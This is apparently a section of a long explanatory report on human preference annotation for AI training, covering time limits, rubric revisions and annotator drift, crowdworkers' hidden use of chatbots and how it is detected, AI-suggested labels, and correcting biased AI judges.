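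The judges answered two-option questions about passages of around 5,000 words. They could see the passage, plus an argument and some quotations for each option, but didn't have time to read everything. The pilot used limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in different rounds, and the limit made "virtually no difference" to accuracy. If anything, judges were slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90.

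This is evidence against a simple rule that more time means better judgments, but we can't learn much about annotation from it. Even two minutes is only enough to read about a tenth of such a passage, so people may have had to use the same shortcuts under all three limits. Parrish and colleagues also raise this possibility. Other differences between the rounds could also have hidden an effect of the time limits.

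In the main experiment, most of the 194 workers didn't use the full 90 seconds they were allowed. The median was 57 seconds when they had both arguments and quotations. Workers who took longer on average weren't more accurate. Workers earned a small fee per question plus a bonus for each correct answer, so they had a reason to finish early and move on to the next question, and a longer limit does little for annotators paid this way.

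Extra time also helps only if annotators can use it to learn something relevant. Skywork's human checkers helped far more once they had search engines and other tools. Searching takes time, so annotators probably need both the tools and the time to use them.

Studies of other tasks have also varied the time allowed. *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) limited how long crowdworkers could view images they had to classify. It cites an earlier study of search results, subtitled "The Unexpected Benefits of Limiting the Time to Judge". *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) varied both how long people had for a critical-thinking task and when they could use a language model. A limit might well help people concentrate on a picture or a search result, but that benefit may not extend to judging a chatbot answer that contains a dozen claims.

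A vendor could run the missing experiment quite cheaply. It would randomly give annotators two, five or fifteen minutes to compare the same pairs of answers, pay them by the hour, and include some pairs where the longer or more confident answer contains a known error. If shorter limits only add noise, annotators' preferences should weaken across all pairs, but if they shift attention to appearances, annotators should start to prefer the faulty answers.

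### What reading speed reveals

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about time and preference comparisons comes from tracking how people read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 1,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Participants had to move the mouse over blurred text to read it, so the researchers could record what they read and for how long.

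Participants often stopped reading an answer before the end. They rarely skipped words at the start but skipped more further in, especially in the answer they rejected. They had no reported deadline, although each of the 300 participants received a flat $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs. A mistake or an important warning in the last paragraph would therefore affect the label less than the same words at the top.

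Annotators reread text in 54 per cent of cases. They reread the answer they ended up choosing more often than the one they rejected, 38 per cent of the time compared with 25. Rereading was more common among annotators who agreed with each other. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often and read more slowly, averaging 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed.

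The difference is small, about six seconds for an average pair of answers totaling 272 words. It also doesn't prove that faster annotators are better, because the study didn't control anyone's speed. The most likely explanation is that close comparisons make people both read slowly and disagree, so a vendor that hurried its annotators wouldn't make the answers any easier to tell apart.

Agreement among annotators doesn't prove accuracy either. If a deadline led them all to choose the more confident answer, agreement and errors would both rise.

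Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use response time as a sign of how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. A fast choice often indicates a strong preference, but some people are always fast and some tasks always take longer. Their method therefore compares times only within similar groups, such as one annotator's own choices, and trains the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the choice was relatively quick. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of standard training with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. The researchers' tests on language models used agreement between annotators instead of response times, so it is still unknown how well the method works with real annotators' times.

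If response times carry this information, a speed score is a poor measure of an annotator's work. It would reward people for being assigned easy pairs and penalise them for thinking about close ones. It would also make the times less useful as data, because an annotator who has to keep up an average speed will rush the close comparisons until they take about as long as the easy ones.

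## What happens when rubrics are revised and annotators adapt?

Annotation projects can last for months, and the same pair of answers may get a different label at the end than at the start. The client or vendor may have changed the rules, or annotators may have come to judge differently under the same rules, which is called annotator drift. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drift simply as labels changing over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. But a change in the labels doesn't reveal its cause, and the two causes need different treatment. If the rules changed, the client wants the new labels because the old ones are out of date, but if the annotators drifted, it isn't obvious which labels to trust.

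### How the rules change

Guidelines are rarely finished when annotation begins. Mercor's *Writing great instructions*, a guide for companies that commission annotation, calls the instructions a "living document" and warns that the workflow almost always changes, often after the first few tasks. It also recommends a "clarification tracker", a spreadsheet of unclear cases. Annotators edit the spreadsheet directly or submit a form, and project leads from the vendor and the customer discuss the case and reply.

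Each reply in effect adds a small rule. Suppose an annotator asks whether an answer to the panicking presenter may suggest breathing exercises, and the leads decide that this counts as medical advice. From then on, answers that suggest them lose, even though the main guidelines haven't changed. Mercor notes that it is tempting to leave such decisions in a Slack channel, where newcomers struggle to catch up. As a result, two annotators working from the same document on the same day can apply different rules.

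Tangermann reports in *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* that Google's raters have to cope with rapidly changing guidelines. For example, until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip Gemini prompts that required expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes new guidelines under which raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about their lack of expertise. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

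One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass a prompt to someone better qualified. Others raised similar concerns in internal chats, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024). Google told Engadget that the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only the parts they understood, such as the formatting.

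Even if the ratings are used only to measure Google's systems, as the company says, the new rule makes results from before and after it hard to compare. Suppose experts find 60 per cent of Gemini's mathematics answers satisfactory, while people who can judge only the layout find 85 per cent satisfactory. If experts gave all the ratings before the change and a quarter of them afterwards, the satisfaction rate would rise from 60 to 79 per cent without any improvement in the answers. Google could avoid this by using the raters' notes to separate the two groups.

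Later guidelines, from April 2025, no longer counted it as a violation when a model repeated a slur that the user had written, according to the Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal that also described GlobalLogic's consensus meetings. Google replied that its hate speech policy had not changed. Both statements can be true, because a policy against generating hate speech can stay the same while the guidelines no longer count repetition as generation. Annotators' labels would still change, because annotators apply the guidelines.

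Google had said something similar about its rules for users a few months earlier. *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced exceptions for certain educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, and stated that the update neither introduced new policies nor changed how Google enforced them. If Google had already been allowing such uses, the new text only described its existing practice. The example shows how a company can rewrite a rule and sincerely say that nothing has changed. However, the policy covers what people may do with Google's tools, so it doesn't explain the raters' rule about slurs.

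### Pooling labels from two rules

Suppose 60 per cent of the labels for a certain kind of case come from an old rule, under which annotators mark it as a violation 90 per cent of the time. The other 40 per cent come from a new rule, under which they mark it as a violation 10 per cent of the time. The share of violations in the pooled data is

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58.$$

Neither rule was meant to produce anything like 58 per cent. Both were clear about this kind of case, but a model trained on the pooled labels would learn to treat it as borderline.

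The pooled data would also make the annotators look unreliable. Two annotators following the same rule agree 82 per cent of the time, but two labels drawn at random from the pool agree only 51 per cent of the time. A developer that didn't know about the revision might conclude that the question is controversial, or pay for better annotators even though the existing ones had followed their instructions.

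Preference comparisons have the same problem. A client might first tell annotators to prefer detailed answers and later tell them to prefer short ones, with the same percentages as above. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the detailed answer scores 2.2 higher than the short one with labels from the old rule, 2.2 lower with labels from the new rule, and 0.32 higher with the pooled labels. At the idealised optimum of reinforcement learning with $\beta = 0.1$, the model trained on the pooled labels would give the detailed answer about 25 times as often as the short one, so it would nearly always follow the old rule.

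Collecting more labels under the new rule fixes the problem slowly. In the example, the new labels must outnumber the old ones by seven to one before the pooled rate of violations falls to 20 per cent, which is still twice the rate among the new labels alone.

A reward model may also fit contradictory preferences by learning irrelevant cues, such as text format. Liu and colleagues saw this tendency in early experiments at Skywork when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences. Suppose the answers that annotators judged under the old rule came from an older model that used more bullet points. The reward model could then learn to reward detail in bulleted answers and penalize it in all others, even though no client asked for that. To keep conflicting preferences out of the same training data, the researchers wrote down in advance what counted as better for each pair.

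### Versioning, relabelling and recalibration

Mercor recommends numbering each version of the instructions to distinguish major from minor changes, such as 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and recording which version the annotator used for each task. Some projects keep a log of changes at the end of the document, while others save a separate copy of each version. Mercor warns that without version numbers, a client may train its model on outdated data or penalise annotators for "mistakes that weren't mistakes" at the time.

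Gold questions need the same care. If a vendor forgets to update the answer key after the change from 90 to 10 per cent, an annotator who follows the new rule will fail about nine in ten of the affected questions, while one who never read the announcement will pass most of them.

A developer without rubric version numbers could sort the labels by date, but annotators may not all read an announcement on the same day, and some will probably keep applying the old rules out of habit. Version numbers don't entirely solve this either, because an annotator may have had older rules in mind than the ones recorded for the task.

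Once a developer knows which labels are out of date, it can delete them or pay for new ones. Relabelling is fairly cheap when the revision is narrow. If a project has 60,000 old comparisons and the new rule affects 5 per cent of them, annotators need to redo 3,000. At one to ten dollars each, roughly the range in Lambert's estimate, that costs between $3,000 and $30,000. Relabelling for a new rule about length or tone would cost far more, because the rule could affect almost every comparison.

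*PrionNER* (Dao, Ly and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that did apply its final rules to its earliest labels. The dataset consists of 317 abstracts of medical papers on prion diseases, which are rare and fatal brain disorders. Annotators labelled every mention of a symptom, test, treatment and so on. Two annotators began with a pilot of 20 abstracts and wrote the first guidelines by resolving their disagreements. They then divided the training abstracts, 151 for one and 96 for the other, and refined the guidelines as they worked. Next, both labelled another 70 abstracts independently. After measuring their agreement, they settled the remaining disagreements and applied those decisions to the training abstracts as well.

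The two annotators' agreement score on the 70 abstracts was 82 out of 100, with a mention counted as agreement only if both had chosen exactly the same words and category. That is a good result for such a detailed task, but it comes from the end of the project and doesn't show how consistent the 247 training abstracts are. Commercial vendors would also find the method harder to use. Dao and colleagues had the same two annotators throughout, but a vendor whose annotators have left has to give the old items to new people, so the annotators change as well as the rule.

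Recalibration changes how annotators label future items but does not change existing labels. Annotators judge a common set of items, compare their choices with agreed answers and discuss the differences. This helps them switch to the new rule after a revision, or brings them back to their earlier standard after drift. A vendor that doesn't know whether the rubric was revised or the annotators drifted could easily recalibrate them to the wrong standard.

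An experiment could separate annotator drift from the effect of a revised rule. Suppose annotators mark 90 per cent of a fixed set of cases as violations in January. In June the vendor gives the same people the same cases, but randomly assigns half of them the old rule and half the new one. The old-rule group marks 80 per cent as violations and the new-rule group marks 10 per cent. Drift accounts for 10 points of the change and the new rule for 70. Without the old-rule group, the vendor would attribute all 80 points to the revision.

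### Criteria that shift during grading

People also revise rubrics because their own standards change as they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) studied nine experienced developers using EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria into automatic checks on a language model's output. The model extracted named entities, such as Nike, from tweets. Participants graded its answers as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that matched their grades.

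Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, at first failed any answer in which an extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", and had to rethink what the rule about hashtags meant. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

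The researchers call this criteria drift. They say people need criteria to grade answers, but also need to grade answers to find out what their criteria are.

One participant twice gave an answer a bad grade without believing it was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. A vendor that rewards self-consistency would encourage this. The annotator would pass the consistency check, but the label would reflect a standard they no longer held.

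The participants had only a short time with the tool, but Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two would have settled their criteria. Participants were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw, and a new model or a reworded prompt produces different answers. The researchers compare them to teachers, who update their marking schemes as they discover common errors, and to courts, which never completely settle their criteria because new cases keep arriving.

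Unlike these developers, annotators in an RLHF project don't write their own rules. But guidelines leave gaps, and the model usually changes between rounds of data collection. Annotators may concentrate on accuracy when an early version often invents facts, then start to notice tone when a later version rarely does. Tone would then count for more in the later labels, even though nobody had revised the guidelines. This is a guess, since the study didn't involve preference comparisons.

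*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people's criteria changed when they saw a model's answers, but questions how much of the change is genuine drift. Some themes became less common at that stage among both experts and ordinary users, possibly because the concrete examples narrowed their attention. Language models that wrote criteria had a similar tendency.

Whether a developer should relabel depends on why the annotators' criteria changed. If annotators have learned what they care about, the developer should redo the early labels. If they have only reacted to the latest batch of answers, their early criteria may be a better guide to unseen answers. The developer could find out by checking whether the early or later criteria better predict the same annotators' judgments of a new batch.

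### Drift that researchers have measured

Drift is easiest to measure when items have correct answers, because it shows up as a loss of accuracy. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which people sorted small pictures into ten categories. They identified nine annotators who had passed the dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine were chosen because their accuracy fell, so they don't show how common such declines are, and some people in any large group will do worse in the second half by chance. But if the declines are real, the attention checks missed them.

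Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. The radiologists correctly cleared 83 per cent of healthy cases in the early morning and 72 per cent in the late morning.

The researchers propose a system that decides whether a person or a model should handle each case. It tracks the person's recent accuracy and relies on them less when it falls. In simulations with experts whose accuracy drifted, it outperformed a system that assumed constant accuracy. A vendor could use the same idea to give less weight to labels an annotator produced during a temporary drop in accuracy. The vendor would need to know which recent labels were correct, though, and nobody can determine that for most preference comparisons.

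Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured drift in a task that is purely a matter of taste. They studied the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as frequent in papers on language technology since 2019. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate without knowing which year each came from. The instructions defined "annoying" by the annotator's own reaction. The pair labelled these uses in two batches on different days, and another set some time later.

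| Uses from 2026 papers | Annoyed the first annotator | Annoyed the second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | about 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Second batch | about 11.5% | 10.0% |
| Later set | 17.9% | 5.0% |

The second annotator's rate nearly doubled between the first two batches but was flat within each, which doesn't fit someone gradually losing patience. The researchers had analysed the first batch before they labelled the second, which may have changed what this annotator noticed. The increase could also be due to chance. With about 250 uses from 2026 in the first batch and 400 in the second, a difference this large would appear by chance roughly one time in twenty.

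In the later set, the two annotators' rates moved in opposite directions. The uses in that set came from different papers, but papers with more annoying uses would probably have raised both rates. The first annotator reported that reading so many examples had made them better at noticing some uses. The two changes partly cancelled out, so the average rose only from 9.9 to 11.5 per cent. A vendor that monitored the average would have missed most of the change in each annotator's rate.

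The researchers also tested for drift by showing every annotator 40 early items again later in each batch, without marking them as repeats. In the first two batches, the first annotator gave the same label 76 per cent of the time and the second 84 per cent, and few items switched to or from "annoying". But this check couldn't detect the second annotator's change, because every item reappeared within its own batch. A vendor that repeats items only within the same week will have the same difficulty detecting changes between months or projects.

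Two features of the study limited the effect of drift. Items appeared in random order, so any change in an annotator's standards affected 2019 and 2026 papers alike, which makes the comparison between years more reliable than either year's rate. Developers can do the same by mixing the answers they want to compare. If annotators rate one model in March and its successor in June, drift may look like a difference between the models. The researchers also kept some 2019 papers in the second batch, because earlier work had found that people apply a category more or less readily depending on how common it is. A vendor that removes easy cases halfway through a project might therefore change the remaining labels even if the guidelines stay the same.

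### Drift in preference data

No long-run study of annotator drift in preference comparisons seems to be public. The three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that people often change their minds, but this is drift only if more people switch in one direction than the other. If equal numbers switch each way between the brisk answer and the sympathetic one, the overall split stays the same.

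Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that sustained stress may change what annotators reward. Vendors may move workers between preference comparisons and safety labelling, which can involve disturbing material. An annotator who has spent weeks on violent text might, for example, come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation.

Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer the sympathetic answer to the presenter when rested, and 85 per cent do when under strain. If half the labels come from people under strain, the sympathetic answer wins 77.5 per cent of the time, and the score gap rises from 0.85 to 1.24. As with other errors that annotators share, more labels wouldn't correct this and agreement checks wouldn't catch it.

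Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis, with five predictions that others can test. They don't measure annotators' stress, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from ranking answers. The idea is hard to test with the available datasets because they often record when someone made a label, but not reliably who made it. They also usually contain nothing about the annotator's workload, breaks or previous tasks.

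Vendors are in a better position, because they assign the tasks and many track working hours. A vendor could have each annotator judge the same few dozen comparisons every couple of months, under the same version of the guidelines. The analysis would have to follow individuals, because pay cuts and cancelled projects change who is doing the work. If the sympathetic answer wins 70 per cent of the comparisons in January and 80 per cent in June, annotators who preferred the brisk one may have left rather than changed their minds.

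## How much annotation is done with AI tools, and what does that change?

An AI may influence a label more than the annotator credited with it. Some annotators secretly ask a chatbot which answer is better, some clients show annotators an AI's suggestion to accept or correct, and some developers have an AI label the data by itself. Usually only the secret use breaks the rules, and it is also the hardest to measure.

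### Hidden use

The best-known estimate dates from June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They then trained a classifier to tell ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written for an older study. It marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46 per cent) as AI-written, 15 of them (33 per cent of the total) with at least 98 per cent confidence. Keystroke records supported the classifier's results, since it marked none of the five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. The sample is small, however, and the margins of error for the two estimates together run from 20 to 61 per cent.

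In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues moved to the recruitment site Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), they first estimated that about a third of 168 participants used AI for the same kind of summary. They then randomly assigned another 720 people to different requests not to use AI and different obstacles to using it.

| Estimated AI use | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
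|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Request to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking participants not to use AI did little on its own, but combining the request with an obstacle nearly halved the rate of AI use. One such obstacle, disabling pasting, also deprives the client of useful evidence of AI use. Asking participants afterwards is no substitute for that evidence, since only 11 admitted using AI out of 31 who had given themselves away, for example by finishing impossibly fast or pasting in parts of ChatGPT's interface.

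The AI summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human summaries did (40 per cent compared with 31 per cent), but they were also much more alike. A client who checked them one at a time would probably have been pleased and would not have noticed the lost variety.

More recent figures for writing tasks are similar. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The figure was 60 per cent among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may simply have missed them. The paper also cites a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of Prolific participants admitted using AI for open-ended questions. (Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts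 of the survey itself.)

These figures all come from writing tasks, so they don't give a rate for preference comparisons. A chatbot can save several minutes on writing a summary but only a click on choosing between two answers, which suggests that annotators who compare answers have less to gain from using one. But reading two long answers and checking their claims is slow, and projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference also require a written justification. A chatbot can do both tasks, and annotators are more tempted to use one when the deadline is tight.

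For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can each have more than ten thousand workers. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". Another had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, said its contracts forbid using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

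These accounts establish that the practice exists and that vendors punish it, but they give no percentage. The number of people caught is also weak evidence of how many weren't.

On one OpenAI project, contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and check, among other things, that the answers aren't too sycophantic. A contractor who uses ChatGPT to do this is relying on a model that may be too sycophantic itself.

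### What copying does to the labels

Copying can make a dataset look better. Suppose any two people agree on 65 per cent of comparisons, and each of them also agrees with a particular AI 65 per cent of the time. Then 40 per cent of the annotators start copying that AI. If the vendor picks two annotators at random, there is a 16 per cent chance that both are copying, in which case they always agree. Otherwise they agree 65 per cent of the time, as before:

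$$0.16 \times 1 + 0.84 \times 0.65 \approx 0.71$$

Measured agreement rises from 65 to 71 per cent, which the vendor could report as an improvement, even though four of the ten annotators now give the AI's answer. The ten labels therefore contain at most seven independent judgments, one of them the AI's. The rise would be smaller if people used different chatbots or if the same chatbot gave different answers to the same question.

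The AI's agreement with the supposedly human labels also rises, from 65 to 79 per cent, because labels copied from the AI always match its own. A developer deciding whether an AI judge could replace annotators might take this as evidence that it could.

Copying can also change which answer wins. In the example of the panicking presenter, suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the sympathetic answer but the AI picks the brisk one. If 40 per cent of annotators copy the AI, the brisk answer gets 58 per cent of the labels. It wins whenever more than about 29 per cent of annotators copy the AI.

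Quality control could make this worse. If three annotators judged each pair and a filter kept only unanimous verdicts, the brisk answer would win 72 per cent of the remaining pairs. Gold questions probably wouldn't catch annotators who copy from a chatbot, since a good chatbot can answer clear-cut questions. Repeated items might not either, because a chatbot given the same pair twice will often give the same verdict.

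### Catching a copied choice

On the OpenAI projects, reviewers look for repetitive words, work submitted suspiciously fast, and punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes. An internal document that Cox obtained tells them not to use detection software, which it calls unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers are not allowed to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They also cannot tell annotators why they suspect them, because that would teach annotators what to hide.

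That secrecy makes sense for catching people, but it leaves wrongly suspected annotators unable to defend themselves. Wrong suspicions could be common even if reviewers are good at spotting AI use. If 10 per cent of annotators use AI, and reviewers flag 80 per cent of them but also 5 per cent of everyone else, then 36 per cent of the people flagged are innocent.

Most of these signs appear only in text. If an annotator only clicks on the better answer, the reviewer can check little besides speed. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the annotators' choices and labels for the same items that the client gets from an AI. It tests whether annotators agree with each other in ways that the AI's labels can't explain.

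For example, among pairs where the AI prefers answer A, careful annotators might choose A 70 per cent of the time. Something about the answers makes them disagree with the AI on the other 30 per cent, and they often notice the same thing, so two careful annotators might agree 75 per cent of the time when they judge the same pair. If the client instead compares one annotator's verdict on one pair with the other's on a different pair, they match only 58 per cent of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). The annotator's score is the difference, 17 percentage points.

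| Annotator | Matches a careful colleague on the same pair | Matches across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Copies the AI | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The copier agrees with a careful annotator nearly as often as another careful annotator does, so a simple agreement check would barely distinguish them. But in this group the copier always chooses A, regardless of what the answers contain, and the score can be used to detect that.

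Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. Nobody knows which annotators in a real dataset cheated, so the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, while others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The new method scored a genuine annotator above a cheater 85 per cent of the time, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for four older methods and 50 per cent for guessing. In unfavourable mixtures of cheaters, the older methods fell to 45 per cent or less, so they tended to rate cheaters above genuine annotators, while the new method fell to 77 per cent.

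This is a good result for data that contain only clicks, but some real annotators still scored below the average cheater. They may have had difficult items, or may already have been cheating. A vendor could use the score to decide whom to look at more closely, but dismissing anyone based on the score alone would be risky.

The method also depends on the client guessing which AI the cheaters use. When the client's labels came from a different model, the method often couldn't remove all the similarity between copiers' answers and human ones. The guarantee covers only simple cheating, in which an annotator judges some items honestly and copies or guesses on the rest. It doesn't cover someone who forms an opinion and then lets a chatbot overrule it in certain cases, which seems a natural way to use a chatbot. The researchers consider such blending unrealistic for people trying to save effort,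 but an annotator might do it out of insecurity.

The score also creates a problem for people with unusual tastes. It rewards agreement with colleagues, so an honest annotator who likes what the others dislike could score below zero. The score alone wouldn't distinguish this person from a saboteur, who could also score below zero. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about sometimes choosing at random and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer.

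### Suggestions built into the task

Annotators aren't cheating when they use an AI suggestion the client provides, but they are supposed to correct it where necessary. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how much people correct such suggestions. They had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. The New York excerpts were about health and vaccination during the Covid pandemic, and annotators could apply any of 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" as a motive for getting vaccinated. Five people judged each excerpt. Some annotators worked without suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

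| New York excerpts | No suggestions shown | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

People who saw the suggestions mostly adopted them, even when the screen labeled them as AI-generated. They seem to have kept paying attention, since they failed comprehension checks no more often than people who didn't see suggestions. They also felt more confident. They didn't save time, but they had to answer an added question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may account for the extra seconds.

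The effect was large enough to change a study's findings. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination when annotators worked without suggestions, with 4 cases in 200 excerpts, but they found 19 cases when they had suggestions. GPT-4 also appeared far more accurate, scoring 0.79 out of 1 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions and 0.47 against labels from people who hadn't.

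Some of the suggestions that annotators adopted may have been improvements, since it is easy to overlook one of 20 labels, but the experiment had no expert answers to check them against. Improvement is a less likely explanation when annotators compare two chatbot answers, because they can see both options. If the tool recommended the sympathetic answer, annotators who accepted it would mostly be deferring on a matter of taste.

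A smaller study of video had a more reassuring result. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2026), 18 volunteers marked the start and end of events in surveillance-style footage, named each event and judged it normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five where an AI had already proposed segments and labels. With the proposals, people were 23 per cent faster, and their agreement with each other rose from 0.62 to 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match.

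The increase seems to have come mainly from closer agreement on timing, while most of the disagreement about meaning remained. With AI help, annotators' end points for the same event were much less scattered, but the variety of event names hardly changed (1.17 with help and 1.18 without, on a standard measure of diversity). Annotators accepted only 24 per cent of the AI's proposed segments unchanged and gave half of them a different label.

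With 18 people and 30 videos, the study could easily have missed a small shift in meaning. The variety of normal and abnormal verdicts did fall slightly, from 0.64 to 0.60. Nobody deleted any of the segments the AI proposed, so people may have been adjusting its output without forming their own view of the video.

The two experiments used different tasks and measures, but one likely reason their results differ is that the AI helped in different ways. In the video study, it did a lot of tedious drawing, and annotators could keep the segment while changing its name. In the conversation study, it suggested the very judgment annotators were asked to make. Recommending a winner in a preference comparison would do the same, so I expect results for comparisons to be closer to those of the conversation study.

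A different kind of help has improved labels, notably at Skywork, where human checkers did best with search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol. Liu and colleagues required checkers to use a search engine for factual claims and to have an AI run any code. Checkers could not rely on an AI for the whole judgment, and they made the final choice themselves. The AI therefore mostly supplied evidence for checkers to weigh, whereas GPT-4 in the conversation study supplied a verdict. Because checkers also used search engines, the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the AI.

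For each pair, Skywork's checkers also saw an AI-drafted guideline and a list of qualities the user would want. These are useful for a coding question. For the panicking presenter, though, an AI that lists "reassuring" among the qualities has more or less chosen the sympathetic answer before the checker starts reading. Liu and colleagues still call the result "human annotation", so a developer's statement that people labelled its data doesn't rule out considerable AI influence.

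### AI judges that learn from people

Skywork also used AI judges that labelled pairs without a person, and human labels taught them how. The process ran in eight rounds:

1. People labelled a small set of pairs under the protocol.
2. The researchers tested the current reward model on those pairs to find its mistakes.
3. They searched a large pool for similar pairs, taking up to eight for each mistake and fewer where the model was right and confident.
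4. Several AI judges labelled the new pairs. Each judge saw similar pairs that people had already labelled, as examples to follow.
5. The researchers trained the next reward model on the AI judges' labels and tested it against the human ones.

In a test of the first round, filtering data with AI judges alone raised the reward model's average score by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the judges human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Having people filter the data raised the score by 2.3 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that their AI judges may not have been good enough, and that stronger models might narrow the gap.

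After the eight rounds, Skywork extended the method to tens of millions of pairs with no further human labels. It used a reward model trained only on the human-verified pairs to help decide which of the others to keep. The tastes of a few checkers can therefore affect far more pairs than they checked. If they happened to like headings, the AI judges would be given examples in which headings win, and could then favor headings in pairs that no person read.

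#### Correcting a biased judge

AI judges have some well-documented biases, including a preference for longer answers, for whichever answer comes first, and for answers that resemble their own. A developer can measure such a bias by having people label some of the same pairs. Suppose an AI judge prefers the longer answer in 80 per cent of 10,000 pairs. On a separate set of 500 similar pairs, the judge prefers the longer answer 78 per cent of the time and people do so 58 per cent of the time. The judge's bias is about 20 percentage points, so the corrected figure for the large set is

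$$80 - (78 - 58) = 60 \text{ per cent}.$$

Pooling the 500 human labels with the 10,000 AI labels would give 79 per cent, because the AI labels far outnumber the human ones. The correction uses the human labels to measure the judge's error, which gives them much more influence on the result. The size of the human-labelled set limits the correction's precision. If people and the judge disagree on 30 per cent of those pairs, chance typically moves the result by about two percentage points with 500 pairs and seven with 50.

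*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds this idea into DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. For each human-labelled pair, the paper's method, DB-DPO, calculates the training penalty twice, once with the human's label and once with the AI's. It then subtracts the average difference from the penalty on the AI-labelled data. Human labels often come from older datasets with different kinds of answers, so the method also gives more weight to the human-labelled pairs that most resemble the AI-labelled ones.

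The researchers tested it with judges they had deliberately biased. A fifth of the labels were trustworthy, and the rest came from the biased judge. The table shows how often an evaluator preferred the trained model's answer to one from the original dataset.

| Task and bias | Ordinary DPO on mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO on trustworthy labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries; judge favours longer ones | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
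| Dialogue; judge favours text it would be likely to write | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

DB-DPO recovered roughly a third of the performance lost to the biased labels. The gain is modest, and each figure comes from a single trained model, so another training run might give a somewhat different one. A second method in the paper, DIPO, which doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula, had mixed results. On summaries, it raised the score from one AI evaluator and slightly lowered the score from another.

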